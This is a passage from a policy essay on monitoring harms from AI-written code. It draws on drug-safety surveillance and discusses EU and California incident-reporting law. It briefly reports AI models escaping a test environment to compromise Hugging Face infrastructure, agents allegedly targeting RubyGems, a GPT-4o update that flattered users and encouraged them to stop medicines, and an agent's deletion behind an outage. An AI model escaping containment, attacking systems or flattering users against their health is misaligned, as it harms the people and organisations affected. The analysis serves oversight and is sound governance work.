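Suppose users publish ten times as large a share of one AI tool's code as of another's. Dividing the vulnerabilities found in public projects by all the lines each tool wrote would make the first tool look ten times as dangerous, even if the two were equally safe. Monitoring therefore needs the number of lines that reached public projects, broken down by model version, month and programming language. A vendor can't get this from its servers alone, because it doesn't see what its users publish.

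The type of task also matters, and vendors can measure it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes Clio, a system Anthropic uses to sort batches of chat transcripts into groups, which Claude then labels. A similar analysis of coding sessions could separate login code from build scripts, which would remove some of the confounding by indication. No vendor has these data for models that people download and run on their own computers.

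### Active surveillance

Unlike spontaneous reporting, active surveillance starts with a defined group of users and counts what happens to all of them, including those who stay well. In the best-known example, the FDA's Sentinel system, health insurers and hospital groups keep their patients' records on their own computers in a shared format. To check a suspected side effect, the FDA defines who counts as a user of the drug, whom to compare them with and which diagnoses count as the harm. A coordinating centre turns these definitions into a program, and each partner runs it on its own data and sends back only summary results.

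The blood thinner dabigatran shows why active surveillance helps. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The older drug warfarin also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had little reason to report it. When the FDA used Sentinel's pilot programme to compare new users of the two drugs, bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. That comparison made little adjustment for differences between the patients, and a later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Active surveillance makes it possible to compare rates of harm because it counts the people taking each drug, but the comparison also has to account for differences between those people.

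A similar system for coding tools could answer this question: of the lines that entered public web applications in March 2026, how many did a given tool write, and how many vulnerabilities surfaced in them within six months, compared with other lines in the same projects? It might work in four steps:

1. Code-hosting companies such as GitHub select the commits and compute a fingerprint of each function, a short code from which nobody can easily reconstruct the text.
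2. Each vendor compares these fingerprints with those of its tool's output and marks the matches by model version.
3. Investigators trace the vulnerabilities to their introducing commits, using the same method for matched and unmatched code.
4. A coordinating centre combines the results and publishes only totals.

The same data could help with individual cases. For the OpenClaw flaw, Anthropic could check whether Claude produced the two lines itself or had first read them in a file from the community plugin. That would settle the largest open question about the case, if the log still exists. Vendors delete many logs within weeks, often long before anyone finds the flaw, and some business customers' contracts forbid storing them at all. Keeping fingerprints longer than the logs would help, although a fingerprint stops matching once a developer edits the function, and very common functions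 would match by coincidence.

Privacy limits such a system. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most information the public needs about AI models would not endanger anyone's privacy, but they make an exception for detailed usage data, which this system would need. Even after names are removed, attackers can sometimes work out whose data it is. Health researchers often withhold very small counts for this reason, but doing the same with vulnerabilities could hide most of the results. If the Georgia Tech tracker split its 78 cases by tool, language and type of flaw, nearly every group would contain only a few cases.

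Vendors would also object that their usage figures are trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues suggest giving sensitive commercial information to the government instead of publishing it, if the government can keep it secure. The published results could then include rates without the usage figures used to calculate them.

A harder problem is that vendors would be counting flaws in their own products, whereas an insurer in the Sentinel system doesn't sell the drug and gains nothing by making it look safe. An auditor would therefore have to check a sample of the vendors' matches. Billing records could be another check, because vendors charge many customers by the amount of text the model produces.

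Active surveillance can't replace reports from people, because it counts only the harms that someone has defined in advance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

### What the law requires so far

Four sets of rules could bear on harm from AI-written code, but none was designed for it.

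| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident with a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | 2 August 2025 |
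| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 11 September 2026, under the regulation as adopted in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | A "critical safety incident" | January 2026 |

Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 73 is in another chapter, and its date did not change. But the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also postpones the section that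 defines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, probably no provider has the duty to report.

Most coding assistants would fall outside Article 73 even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness, and the Act's list does not include writing software. AI safety components in critical infrastructure do count as high-risk, but an agent that only writes code for a power station is not obviously such a component, even if the finished program is.

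Article 73 is still instructive because it doesn't require proof of causation. The European Commission's *Article 73* says a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, it is ten days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough. A first report may be incomplete. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient.

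A provider could still avoid reporting by blaming the user. The Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to, so the provider can conclude that there was no reportable incident and that the 15 days never began. If Kiro had counted as high-risk and the damage had been serious enough, Amazon's explanation of the outage as "user error" would have raised the question of whether it had to report.

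The article also requires a provider that is investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule would be worth adopting for coding tools. It could require vendors to keep each withdrawn model available for, say, two years, so that investigators could still replay a task.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the large models that many coding agents run on, and it has already led to incident reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an earlier case in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its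 agents had tried to exploit security flaws in RubyGems, so the dispute is partly about facts that outsiders mostly cannot check. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

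*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. In these incidents, agents attacked other systems. An unnoticed flaw that an agent leaves in someone's program would rarely be as severe.

SB 53 sets an even higher bar. Its critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it, if either leads to death or injury. They also include catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OpenClaw flaw, the Kiro outage and the Moltbook exposure would not qualify.

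The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant of the four because it applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Non-commercial open-source projects have lighter duties or none, and a website such as Moltbook would probably fall outside the law. Nobody seems to have exploited the OpenClaw flaw, so the law would not have required anyone to report it either.

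The Act does not require manufacturers to state whether AI wrote the flawed code. Adding that question to the final report, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would take little effort and provide evidence on the vulnerabilities that matter most. Manufacturers can read their own session logs and deleted branches, which outside trackers can't.

### Early warning or proof

People who design reporting systems disagree about how much evidence a report should require. Requiring reporters to prove the cause first would prevent most early warnings. Proving that a tool caused a single flaw can take a careful trace, a search for older copies and dozens of runs of the original model. The company under suspicion also holds much of the evidence and has little reason to hurry.

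Publishing every suspicion does harm too. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that said deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline called the post a "study". Reports that CVEs were the "direct result" of AI-generated code similarly overstated the evidence.

Unproven accusations may also lead developers to hide their use of AI, which they can do with one line in a settings file. Suppose developers disclose a tool in 80 per cent of the commits they make with it, but in only 40 per cent after bad publicity. The number of recorded cases would halve, and the tool would seem safer even if its code had not changed. The evidence would also get worse, because the developers who still disclose their use may differ from those who stopped. We don't know how many developers would react this way.

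Drug safety regulators collect reports on suspicion and judge the cause later. Under US rules, a company must report a serious and unexpected event within 15 days of learning of it, "whether or not considered drug related". Causality grades, statistical screening and studies such as Sentinel's come afterwards, and regulators normally wait for some of this evidence before they change a drug's label or withdraw the drug.

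The approach depends on people understanding what a raw report means, and many don't. The US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, is open to the public. Dai and colleagues use it as an example of reporting that works, because frequent reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination led to further investigation. But many people also treated the raw number of reported deaths as deaths caused by the vaccines, despite warnings in the system that a report doesn't establish a cause. Warnings alone probably won't stop people from misreading a list of AI-linked CVEs either.

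It would be safer to set a low threshold for submitting a case and a higher one for naming a tool in public. In aviation, pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the regulator, so they don't have to report themselves to the body that could punish them. Developers could likewise report AI-written flaws to an organisation that doesn't decide whether their code gets merged. Vendors might use the confidential stage to keep cases from being published. To limit this, the organisation could publish each record after a set period, such as 90 days, with whatever grade it had by then, including "unassessable".

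Researchers also disagree about which harms to include. CSET's researchers want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because in other fields overly broad criteria have sometimes buried the useful reports. They would combine mandatory reports from AI model developers with voluntary ones from users. They also warn that companies often fail to comply even with mandatory reporting, and that reviewing reports is expensive. The US programme for mandatory cyber incident reports is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

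For AI-written code, starting narrow seems right, as long as the reporting system limits which harms qualify and doesn't require reporters to prove the cause first. It could begin with only exploited vulnerabilities and accept any reasonable suspicion that AI wrote the code. That would produce few enough cases for people to grade properly.

### AI harms outside code

Nobody keeps a history like Git's for most AI harms outside code, but some systems produce something close. Dai and colleagues describe an AI tool that writes notes during doctors' appointments. Clinicians can report problems by submitting the AI's text with their edits, and an investigator can compare the two much as they would compare a commit with its fix.

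A chatbot's transcript records what the model wrote but not what happened to the reader. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It was fairly easy to trace the bad advice to the update, because the fault was in the text and many users noticed it soon after the change. It would be much harder to show that the update caused an illness, because an investigator could replay the conversation to see how often the model gives the same advice, but could not learn from this whether the patient would have stopped the medicine anyway.

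Social media exposed the GPT-4o problem, but it works best for faults that make entertaining posts. In 2025, Dai and colleagues therefore proposed "aggregated individual reporting", a permanent channel through which people would report bad experiences with one particular AI system. The organisation running it would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. This remains a proposal, and they know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

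Like a vulnerability database, such a channel would lack a denominator. In another study, Dai and colleagues found that posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support on a ChatGPT forum grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They point out that, without usage data, the posts can't establish why they grew or how common such use is. OpenAI could count the conversations, just as vendors of coding tools can count lines of code.

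When an AI agent takes actions instead of writing text, a log of those actions would replace the commit history as evidence. In the Kiro case, it would show which commands the agent ran, what its permissions were and whether the engineer approved the deletion. Companies would have to decide to keep such logs before an incident happens. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also warns that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough for investigations.

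Deepfakes are among the hardest cases to monitor because often no company can keep logs. Uber suspended its self-driving tests at once after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but anonymous users had copied the popular deepfake programs thousands of times before any authority noticed, and nobody can recall those copies. Abraham and colleagues estimate that risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and that later international agreements and laws had no such effect. The evidence is thin because almost no deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020. But platforms such as TikTok can see the fakes people upload and how many others watch them, so they can probably count this kind of harm better than the software's makers can.
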